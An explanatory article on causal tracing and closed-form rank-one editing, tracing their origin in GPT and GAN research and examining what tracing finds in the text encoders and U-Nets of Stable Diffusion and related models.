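# Causal tracing and closed-form knowledge editing in text-to-image models

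## What are causal tracing and rank-one editing, and what is there to trace in an image generator?

Causal tracing and closed-form editing are techniques for studying and changing a trained neural network. Causal tracing locates the internal states on which a particular output depends. An experimenter damages the input, restores one internal state to the value it had with the original input, and measures how much of the original output returns. Closed-form editing changes what the network has learned by computing a new weight matrix from a formula, rather than through the many small adjustments used in ordinary training. The simplest case is the rank-one edit, which adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to the matrix.

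Both techniques became widely known in 2022 through work on facts in GPT language models. From 2023, researchers applied them to text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Such a model learns from its training images what a Van Gogh looks like, that roses are usually red, and which face goes with which name. People may want to change some of this later, because an artist objects to imitations or a fact goes out of date, and training the whole model again is expensive. Pairing the two techniques is attractive because if tracing shows where a piece of knowledge is stored, an editor can change that part of the model and leave the rest alone.

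### From clinical trials to language models

Causal tracing is based on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting a treatment's effect into the routes by which it acts. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models and explains it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients headaches, those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin itself affects the illness. The drug's total effect therefore has an indirect part, which runs through the aspirin (the mediator), and a direct part, which does not.

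In a language model, the treatment is a change to the text, and the mediator is some component inside the network. GPT models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has two parts. The attention part, divided into parallel "heads", moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of two matrices with a nonlinear step between them, processes each position separately.

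Vig and colleagues traced gender bias. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" at 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they left "nurse" in the text, set that neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man", and computed the ratio again. For the direct effect, they changed the text to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". They could measure these effects separately because a network can run the same sentence under any combination of settings, whereas researchers in a clinical trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

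The effects were concentrated. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six heads picked by the selection procedure were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. A network with random weights showed no such pattern, so training must have produced it. For neurons, the strongest effects were instead in the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and the first hidden layer. The location of the effects already depended, then, on which kind of component the experimenters changed.

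### Three runs and a fact about Seattle

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this into the procedure that later work on image models copies. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right continuation is "Seattle". The procedure needs three runs:

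1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenters save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle"), after which the model usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run they keep the noise but overwrite one state, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. Everything downstream then proceeds undisturbed.

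Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h}[o]$ for its probability when the experimenters restore the state $h$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,\,h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Much weaker noise barely changes the model's answer, so there is too little effect to attribute to individual states.

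The main experiment covered 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right word from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last subject token, recovered 8.7 of those points on average. Restoring states in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, but this was expected because the model's prediction comes from there, so the new finding was the effect in the middle layers.

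Tracing the MLP and attention modules separately showed that MLP outputs at the last subject token had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring a single module of either type did almost nothing, so these figures come from restoring modules in ten neighbouring layers at once. The experiment can therefore identify a region of the network but not a single matrix.

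A further test supports the role of the MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but held the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the low layers then lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs. Disabling attention in the same way produced no such gap. They inferred that as the model processes the last token of a name, middle-layer MLPs add stored properties of the thing named, and attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The pattern was similar in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, although attention in the earliest layers mattered more in them. There were exceptions. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" the word "Electric" played little part in recalling the company's Tokyo headquarters.

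### A weight matrix as a memory

If facts are stored in the MLPs, it should be possible to change a fact by changing an MLP's weights. Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this. ROME is based on the linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which a matrix $W$ stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key $k$ and a value $v$. Multiplying $W$ by a key retrieves the value $v \approx Wk$. In ROME, $W$ is the second matrix of one MLP, the key is the matrix's input when the model has just processed a subject's name, and the value is what the MLP then adds to the model's running state.

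Put all the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. Assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit, the matrix with the smallest $\|WK - V\|^2$. Such a matrix satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The edit should now store a new pair, $k_*$ and $v_*$, exactly, and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_* .$$

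This is a standard problem, least squares with an equality constraint. Solving it with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives $\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtract the equation for the old $W$, write $C$ for $KK^\top$, and the unknown values $V$ drop out:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix. The column vector $\Lambda$ is the wanted value minus the value the old matrix gives for the new key, divided by a number chosen so that $\hat{W}$ maps that key exactly to the wanted value. The matrix $C$ records which directions the stored keys occupy and how heavily. Nobody has the true list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ by running Wikipedia text through the model, which they need to do only once per layer.

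The factor $C^{-1}$ limits the damage to other memories by making the update smaller along directions that existing keys use heavily. For any other key $k$, the output of the matrix changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. Suppose keys have two components and the first is used more heavily, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. For the new key $k_* = (1, 1)$, the update direction $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.25, 1)$. The output for the key $(1, 0)$ then changes by a fifth as much as the output for $k_*$, and the output for $(0, 1)$ by four fifths as much. Without $C^{-1}$, both would change by half as much.

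ROME has to choose the pair $(k_*, v_*)$ before it writes to the matrix, and only that write has a closed form. It computes $k_*$ by averaging the key over many short random texts that end in the subject's name, so that the edit does not depend on one phrasing. It finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, optimizing the vector so that the model predicts the new object when the vector replaces the MLP's output, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "{subject} is a".

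One test of ROME used 7,500 counterfactual statements, such as "Pierre Curie's field was medicine." After an edit, GPT-2 XL assigned the new object a higher probability than the old one nearly every time, and did so in 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the right answer in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%. ROME edits work in only one direction, so editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change how the model completes the reversed sentence, which starts from Seattle.

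Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers. This matched the traces, and Meng and colleagues took it as confirmation of their tracing results. That inference is open to dispute, because *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to another family of language models, cites evidence that the location with the strongest trace is not always the best one to edit.

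### The edit began with pictures

The rank-one rule is two years older than ROME and was first used on an image generator. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a vector of random numbers into an image in a single pass. The GANs it used take no prompt. Meng and colleagues credit the 2020 paper for the rule in their ROME paper, and David Bau is a lead author of both. Announcing the work, Bau (2020) compared earlier edits of single images to changing fields in a database record, and the rank-one edit to changing the logic of the program.

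In a GAN, the key is the feature vector at one location of the partly generated image, and the value is the small patch of features that the layer produces there. A convolutional layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and a 3 × 3 window can be reshaped into a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns that looks up a patch for each key. The matrix is usable as a memory because the same key fits similar places in many images, such as the heads of horses. The layers also apply nonlinear steps after the multiplication, so the complete formula does not work, and Bau and colleagues kept the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ but found $\Lambda$ by optimization. ROME did not need to optimize $\Lambda$ because the MLP matrix it edits is a plain linear map.

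A user of their system copied an object from one generated picture, pasted it into another, and marked a few similar places to show where else the change should apply. After a user pasted a helmet onto one horse's head, the model drew horses in hats from then on. A generator of church pictures had learned to imitate stock-photo watermarks, and 1,000 samples contained 64 visible marks in the middle of the picture and 26 at the bottom. A rank-one edit removed them all. The earlier technique of switching off whole units, 60 of them in this case, left four marks and distorted the pictures. Another edit, which turned domes into spires, changed 92% of dome pixels as intended, compared with 41% for fine-tuning every weight. Fine-tuning also altered far more of the picture outside the domes.

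In this work, the user pointed at a place in the picture and the method edited a layer chosen in advance, without tracing. Bau and colleagues expected that people would want to rewrite models such as GPT-3 in the same way. Researchers later applied rank-one editing to language models, combined it with causal tracing, and then brought both back to image generators, which had changed a good deal by then.

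### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

Given the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", an image generator first runs a text encoder, which splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into a vector. In Stable Diffusion 1, this is the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions on 400 million pairs from the web. The encoder has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The vector for "Gogh" can therefore carry information about "Van", but not the reverse. As in GPT, this makes the last subject token special because it is the first whose vector can carry information about the whole subject.

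Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and the other expands the grid back into an image. All of the generation happens on this grid.

The second large network, the U-Net, does that work by removing noise. Training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the latent of a real image, in an amount that depends on a time step $t$, to produce a noisy latent $z_t$. The U-Net, written $\epsilon_\theta$, learns to predict the noise from $z_t$, $t$ and the prompt's token vectors $c$ by minimizing the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the U-Net predicts, and repeats.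 *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps per image to compare several versions of Stable Diffusion. After the last step, the decoder expands the latent into pixels.

The prompt acts on the picture through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Let $\varphi$ be the feature vector at one location of the unfinished image and $c_i$ the vector of the prompt's $i$-th token. The layer computes

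$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i\, W_V c_i, \qquad m_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_Q\varphi)\cdot(W_K c_i)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the image features at each location into a vector of length $d$, and the key matrix $W_K$ does the same for each token. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well they match, and softmax converts these scores into positive weights $m_i$ that add up to 1. Each location then receives the weighted average of the vectors that the value matrix $W_V$ produces from the tokens. For a patch of roof, for example, the largest weight might be on "house". The U-Net also has self-attention layers, in which image locations exchange information, and convolutional blocks.

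Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, count 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the model's parameters. They also point out that $W_K c_i$ and $W_V c_i$ depend only on the text, so they stay the same at every time step and for every image. This made $W_K$ and $W_V$ an early target for closed-form edits. The keys of an attention layer are different from the keys in ROME. In an edit of $W_K$ or $W_V$, the token vector $c_i$ plays the role of ROME's key $k_*$.

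One more device sits on top of all this. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its condition, by replacing the condition with an empty one in a random share of training examples. At each step of generation the network runs twice, and the sampler uses the mixture

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t),$$

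where the last term is the prediction without a prompt and $w$ sets the strength. (The time step is left out for brevity.) A positive $w$ pushes the picture away from what the network would draw with no prompt. As the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026) puts the trade, pictures then match the prompt better and vary less.

The versions of Stable Diffusion differ in the sizes of these parts. The figures come from Podell and colleagues:

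| Version | Text encoder | Length of a token vector | U-Net parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | 768 | 860 million |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 1,024 | 865 million |
| XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 2,048 | 2.6 billion |

The XL version concatenates the outputs of its two text encoders. It also gives the U-Net a single vector summarizing the whole prompt, so the text no longer enters the U-Net only through cross-attention.

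### Tracing without a next word

Text-to-image models have two networks to trace, the text encoder and the U-Net, whereas GPT has one. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) traced them separately in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. For both networks, they added noise to the embedding of the words that name the attribute, such as "Van Gogh". In the text encoder, they then restored one layer's state at one token, much as Meng and colleagues had done, and generated an image from the result. In the U-Net, they restored a whole layer at a time, out of 70.

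Tracing is also more complicated in an image generator because the U-Net runs at every step, and guidance doubles the number of runs, whereas GPT computes its next-word probability in one pass. Basu and colleagues restored the chosen layer at every step. This keeps the experiment manageable, but the results cannot show whether a layer matters early, when the layout forms, or late, when the details form. Guidance also magnifies the effects of tracing, because any change in the prediction made with the prompt is multiplied by $1+w$ in the mixture.

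The hardest difference to get around is in the output. "Seattle" has a probability, and the model itself supplies it. A picture has no such number for "looks like a Van Gogh", and its appearance varies with the random noise at the start. Basu and colleagues therefore let a second model judge: they computed the CLIP score between the restored picture and the original caption. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it through the vectors $e_I$ and $e_T$ that CLIP assigns to the image and the text:

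$$\text{CLIP score} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(e_I, e_T),\, 0).$$

In practice the cosine runs from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the range to about 0 to 1. Work on image generators often multiplies the cosine by 100 instead. Orgad and colleagues report a score of 31.24 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on everyday captions, which is evidently on that scale.

Hessel and colleagues built the score to grade captions. For literal descriptions of photographs, it agreed with human ratings better than older measures that rely on reference captions, but it did less well on news captions, which require background knowledge. When they changed one noun in a true caption ("motorcycle" to "bicycle"), the true caption scored higher than the altered one 87.2% of the time. A tracer instead keeps the caption fixed and changes the picture, and the score can then miss differences that are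 plain to people. In the user study by Podell and colleagues, the two variants of SDXL together received about 85% of the votes against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but the CLIP scores did not reflect the improvement.

CLIP scores call for extra care with Stable Diffusion 1 because its text encoder also comes from CLIP. The scoring model and the encoder learned from the same kind of training, so they may well share blind spots. The scores are also harder to interpret than probabilities. Meng and colleagues could report that a state restored 8.7 of 18.6 points of probability, but a rise of a few hundredths in cosine similarity means little until it is compared with the scores of the clean and corrupted images.

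## What does causal tracing find inside Stable Diffusion?

Basu and colleagues traced the two networks in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got very different results. In the U-Net, many layers could each restore a lost attribute to the picture, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. In the text encoder, only one state could, and it sits at the start of the network, whereas Meng and colleagues had found the strongest effects in the middle of GPT. Basu and colleagues concluded that knowledge is spread over many layers in the U-Net but stored in one place in the text encoder. The experiments show only which states can repair a picture when an experimenter copies them from an undamaged run.

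### Captions and a cut-off

To trace an attribute, Basu and colleagues needed captions in which one word or name supplies it, so that noise on that word leaves the rest of the description alone. They filled in four templates:

| Attribute | Template | Combinations | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A photo of *object* in *location* | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | A *object* in the style of *artist or period* | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
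| Color | A *color* *object* | 80 objects, 7 colors | 560 |
| Action | An *animal* *action* | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |

They also wrote 96 captions about viewpoint and 96 about the number of objects. The main results omit these because Stable Diffusion often got them wrong even without noise, which left no correct output for a restoration to recover.

With CLIP scores in place of probabilities, a layer's indirect effect is the restored picture's score minus the corrupted picture's. The corrupted picture's score is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues compared layers by the restored picture's score alone.

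That still leaves open how high a score has to be. In the published version of the paper, Basu and colleagues add that faithful and unfaithful pictures differed little in score, so they brought in human judges. For ten captions per attribute, people marked whether the picture from each restoration was faithful to the caption. The layers that passed for all ten captions form a set $S$. Write $x_{a,i}$ for the picture that results from restoring layer $a$ with caption $c_i$. Basu and colleagues averaged the CLIP score of each of these layers over the ten captions and took the lowest average as the cut-off:

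$$\tau = \min_{a \in S}\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{CLIPScore}(x_{a,i},\, c_i).$$

They then applied $\tau$ to the full set of captions and called the layers that reached it "causal" for that attribute.

The human ratings tie the score to something people can see, which a CLIP score alone would not do. But ten captions is a small sample, and dropping the corrupted picture's score means that a layer can score well without restoring anything. For example, an apple may well come out red even after noise has wiped out the word "red", and every layer then scores well on that caption. This raises all layers equally and leaves their order unchanged, but it can push layers over a cut-off that was set using other captions.

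A cut-off also turns a graded effect into a yes or a no. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against this in exploratory work. Activation patching is the general name for copying internal states from one run into another. A state that contributes to the result can fall just short of the cut-off and look irrelevant, while the state that pushes the result past it looks like the only one that matters. The warning applies most directly to the text encoder, where the main claim is that exactly one state is causal.

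### Many layers in the U-Net

The U-Net first shrinks its grid of image features in a series of "down" blocks, processes the smallest grid in a middle block, and enlarges it again in "up" blocks. Of the 70 layers that Basu and colleagues list, 26 are in the down blocks, 5 in the middle block and 39 in the up blocks. Going by their names, 22 are ResNet blocks, which apply convolutions, and there are 16 each of self-attention, cross-attention and feedforward layers. A feedforward layer is the U-Net's counterpart to GPT's MLP.

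Causal layers turned up in all three parts, most densely on the way up. These are some of the layers that Basu and colleagues illustrate with pictures:

| Attribute | Restored by | Not restored by |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The first self-attention layer | A cross-attention layer in the third down block |
| Objects | The second ResNet block of the second down block | The first cross-attention layer |
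| Action | The cross-attention layer in the middle block | A cross-attention layer in the third down block |
| Color | A feedforward layer in the second down block | The feedforward layer in the middle block |

Of the four attributes, the first self-attention layer restored only style, and the middle cross-attention layer restored only action. Basu adds in *Interpretable Generative AI*, a set of slides on this work, that the ResNet block in the objects row was causal for all four attributes.

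Basu and colleagues did not expect cross-attention layers to have so little causal effect, since the prompt enters this U-Net only through those layers. They write that cross-attention layers are not causally important and that much of the knowledge sits in ResNet and self-attention blocks. Their own result for actions is an exception, so it is more accurate to say that cross-attention layers are mostly not causal.

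### One state in the text encoder

The encoder's 12 blocks contain 24 layers to trace at every token. For all four attributes, only restoring the first self-attention layer at the last subject token recovered faithful images.

The slides show an example with the caption "Photo of a bottle in a room". Adding noise to "bottle" removes the bottle from the picture. Restoring the first self-attention layer brings it back when done at "bottle", but not at "room" or any of the three words before "bottle". Restoring the ninth self-attention layer does not bring it back at any of these words, including "bottle".

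The last subject token was also decisive in GPT-2 XL, but the strongest effects there came from MLPs in the middle layers. Basu and colleagues present this as a sharp contrast between language models and CLIP.

The contrast is less certain than it looks, because the two groups probably restored different things. In their main experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a token's whole running state. If Basu and colleagues had done the same, restoring the state just before the first MLP would have produced the same image as restoring it just after, because an MLP processes each position separately and turns a clean state into a clean state. But only the earlier restoration passed the test, so Basu and colleagues seem to have restored each layer's own contribution, the part it adds to the running state.

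In GPT, restoring a single contribution did almost nothing, and the MLP result depended on restoring ten layers together. Finding 23 of 24 layers ineffective is therefore roughly what the same test would have shown in GPT, so the one effective layer is the result that needs explaining.

### Sufficient, necessary or neither

Restoration tests whether a state is sufficient to recover an output. The opposite experiment copies a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the clean state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, illustrating this with a hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In its first layer, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron combines the two words and produces "Prize".

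If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the attention head does not, because the neuron also depends on "Peace", which is still corrupted. Someone using only restoration would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part. Damaging one component at a time in a clean run would show that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings all contribute.

Cross-attention in Stable Diffusion may well be a case of this kind. All 16 cross-attention layers receive the damaged prompt, so restoring one leaves 15 that still pass on noise. If drawing a vase requires clean output from several of these layers, restoring any one of them won't bring the vase back, even though the prompt can affect the image only through these layers.

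Later work by the same group supports this explanation. The second half of Basu's slides describes experiments in which a small set of cross-attention layers jointly controls what the model draws. These experiments come from *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). The group turned to this approach after causal tracing failed to find localized knowledge in newer models such as Stable Diffusion XL.

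### The clean picture comes along

Restoring a layer of the U-Net has a more basic problem. The layer outputs a grid of features, one vector for each image location, which the network computes from the latent at that step. Restoration copies this grid from the clean run into the corrupted one. Partway through the clean run, the latent already holds a rough airplane in the style of Van Gogh, so the copied features may simply describe that airplane.

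The style result is the clearest case. In each pass through the U-Net, the first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, where the prompt enters, so its output depends only on the noisy latent and the time step. This output is $f(z_t, t)$ in the clean run and $f(z_t^*, t)$ in the corrupted run. If both runs start from the same noise, the two outputs are identical at the first step, and restoration changes nothing. At later steps they differ only because the latents $z_t$ and $z_t^*$ have diverged.

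So when this layer restores Van Gogh's style, the style must come from the clean picture in progress. The layer receives no words during a pass, so it cannot be where the model turns "Van Gogh" into brushstrokes. This is an inference from the order of the layers, not the result of a further experiment, but it is hard to avoid.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring the ResNet block from the objects row still brought back the right object, while restoring randomly chosen non-causal layers did not. They interpret this to mean that the activations of certain layers act as signatures of an attribute and can bypass the prompt completely. But if an object reappears without help from the prompt in the later layers, the restored features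 must already have contained it, and those features came from a run with the full caption. The same ResNet block was also causal for all four attributes, as one would expect if its features were a copy of the picture.

Copying would also explain why ResNet blocks did better than cross-attention layers. A ResNet block outputs its input plus the changes it has computed, so restoring it replaces the whole feature map at that point, while a cross-attention layer outputs only the changes. If Basu and colleagues overwrote each layer's own output here, as they seem to have done in the text encoder, restoring a ResNet block carried over far more of the clean image than restoring a cross-attention layer, regardless of what either kind of layer stores.

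Depth matters for a similar reason. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a state restored late in a network already reflects clean versions of all the layers before it. Restoring the U-Net's last layer would reproduce the clean run's noise prediction at every step, and therefore the clean image. This alone may explain why causal layers are denser in the U-Net's upsampling path.

The same property of feature maps complicates concept removal. Replacing entire feature maps in a diffusion model often disrupts unrelated parts of the image, so *ActErase* (2026), which removes concepts by replacing activations during generation, replaces them only in masked regions.

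However, copying can't fully explain these results, because the first self-attention layer restored style without restoring objects. If every restored layer carried over the complete picture, each would restore every attribute. The traces therefore give some evidence about what kind of visual information each layer's output carries. A further test would take the restored features from a clean run that started from different noise. If the airplane's position transferred along with the style, the layer would be passing on a particular picture, while a transfer of style alone would strengthen the case for something more general.

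The closest thing to a test of necessity covers only training images that a model has memorized and reproduces on request. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that switching off large numbers of neurons in the U-Net's convolutional and fully connected layers lowered image quality, but the model still reproduced the memorized images faithfully. One test disabled a random half of the neurons in convolutional layers on the U-Net's downsampling path. The search for memorizing neurons therefore concentrated on the cross-attention value layers. This nearly reverses the ranking that Basu and colleagues obtained from restoration.

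Causal tracing does not prove that convolutional layers store no knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda note that damaging one component at a time misses any component with a backup elsewhere. The method would therefore miss knowledge that a network stores in several places at once.

Researchers can also trace without transferring any part of the picture. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine which words appear on a sign or a T-shirt. They overwrote only the keys and values that attention layers compute from the prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL these depend on the text alone, so the intervention cannot carry over features of a finished image. Three of the model's cross-attention layers stood out. Lettering is a narrow attribute, so the result is only weak evidence about styles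 or objects. Even so, cross-attention looks far more important when researchers change its text input than when they restore its output one layer at a time.

### One step from the damaged word

The causal state in the text encoder raises a different doubt, because successfully restoring the image from it may show only that a clean copy of the word arrived early enough. The state lies right next to the place where the noise was added. It is the first self-attention layer's output at "bottle", a weighted average over the first few words of the caption, passed through the layer's value and output matrices. Copying it from the clean run puts a lightly processed version of the undamaged word back into the encoder, with nearly all of the network still to come. For a name of several tokens, such as "Van Gogh", this layer is also the first point at which the last token can receive information from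 the earlier ones.

Restorations in later layers are at a disadvantage because the damage has already spread. In every attention layer, the tokens after "bottle" can attend to it, and so can the padding that fills the caption up to a fixed length. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that CLIP's text encoder doesn't mask the padding, so the padding vectors also take on some of the prompt's meaning. When an experimenter restores the ninth self-attention layer at "bottle", the positions after it have already attended to the noisy version nine times, and only three attention layers remain. The U-Net then receives all of these vectors, only one of which the restoration directly repaired.

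Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, observed this kind of spread in CLIP's text encoder. They used pairs of captions that differ in one word, such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". They copied individual states from the negated caption into the other and measured how much CLIP's match between caption and image changed. With the word embeddings counted as layer 0, the effect stayed at the changed word through layer 3 and dropped sharply there at layer 4. It then moved to the last two positions and finally to the last one alone.

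A path like this has to begin at the changed word, whatever the network stores there. Quantmeyer and colleagues therefore excluded the word's own embedding and the encoder's final output, and looked for mediators only between them. The state that Basu and colleagues found comes immediately after the embedding.

Evidence from the encoder's output complicates this account. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) kept one token's output vector, replaced all the others with those of blank padding, and generated an image. In 89% of cases, at least one token of a word or phrase was enough by itself to make the thing named appear. For "pelican", which the model splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", the sufficient token was "lic". Their main results come from FLUX, whose T5 encoder reads in both directions, but they report the same overall pattern for a model with a CLIP encoder.

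If the final vector for "bottle" is enough to draw a bottle, the information is still at that position in the last layer, so late restoration must fail for some other reason. Kaplan and colleagues left the other positions blank, but in the traces of Basu and colleagues those positions still held vectors from the noisy caption, which may have overwhelmed the repaired one. Alternatively, restoring a single layer's contribution may repair only part of the token's state. On either explanation, a layer can carry the information even when restoring it fails.

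These points weaken the step from "restoring this state brings the image back" to "the model stores the knowledge here", but they don't make the finding wrong as a description of what restoration does. *Weight Patching* (2026), which studies language models, describes activation patching as a way to find where a signal becomes causally effective, including sites that only route or collect it. *Where To Look?* (2026) shows a related problem in CLIP's image encoder, where tokens with a strong causal effect for the query "the lady with the blue shirt" were not always on the lady. In one example, a token had a causal contribution of 0.718, although the overlap between its image patch and the target was only 4.9% of their combined area.

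Basu and colleagues' editing results also support their reading, since a closed-form edit to the first self-attention layer changed what the model draws, while the same edit to the other 11 did not. But *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edited MLPs in the text encoder of the same Stable Diffusion version, and for most facts its edits worked best in layers 7 and 9, where the traces had found nothing. An edit can evidently succeed at any of several points between the word and the picture.

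Basu and colleagues treat the encoder's state as only part of the model's knowledge. They note as a limitation that their edit leaves the concept in the U-Net, so a carefully optimized prompt could still make the model draw it.

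## Does the Stable Diffusion result hold in other U-Net models?

The 2023 traces covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Samyadeep Basu, Keivan Rezaei and colleagues repeated them on four other models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They found the single causal state in the text encoder again in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) or DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net model that Stability AI released in 2023.

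Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the same CLIP encoder as version 1.4, so it is hardly a new test of the text encoder. Version 2.1 is a better test because its encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H, was trained separately, though it has a similar design. In that encoder, the first self-attention layer at the last subject token was again the only state that restored the picture.

The two failures have plausible explanations, though neither is proven. In SDXL, two text encoders each supply part of every token vector. If noise damages the name in both encoders, restoring a state in one repairs only that encoder's part. Restoring the same state in both would test this. DeepFloyd uses a T5 encoder, in which each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. Noise on "Van Gogh" can therefore reach every token in the first layer, including the words before the name, and the last subject token is no longer the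 first place where information from the whole name is combined.

The U-Net results changed too. In SDXL, about 5% of the U-Net's 227 layers, or roughly eleven, were causal. In DeepFloyd, no layer had a strong effect. That is odd if restoration works mainly by copying the clean image back in, since a layer close to the output should then be able to do it in any U-Net. Tracing no longer showed where to edit, and Basu, Rezaei and colleagues replaced it with a different experiment.

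### Two prompts in one picture

The new method, LocoGen, uses a prompt swap. Most cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few neighbouring layers receive another, such as "a painting". If the house loses its Van Gogh look, those few layers control the style. The search runs as follows:

1. Collect $N$ prompts $T_i$ that contain the attribute, and pair each with a target prompt $T'_i$ that removes or updates it.
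2. Choose a window size $m$, starting small. In a U-Net with $M$ cross-attention layers, there are $M-m+1$ windows of $m$ adjacent layers.
3. For each window, generate a picture from every pair. The layers in the window receive $T'_i$ at every denoising step, and all the others receive $T_i$.
4. Average the CLIP scores of the pictures for each window and keep the best window.
5. If the best average does not reach a preset threshold, increase $m$ and search again. The result is the smallest window that works.

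Write $x_{i,j}$ for the picture from pair $i$ when the window starts at layer $j$. For styles and objects, LocoGen picks the window with the lowest average match to the original prompt:

$$j^* = \arg\min_j\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}(x_{i,j},\, T_i).$$

For facts, it picks the window with the highest average match to the target prompt, which is the updated answer. "The British Monarch" becomes "Prince Charles", and "The President of the United States" becomes "Joe Biden". For objects, the target is a more generic or different thing, so "R2D2" becomes "robot", and "Snoopy" and "cat" both become "dog".

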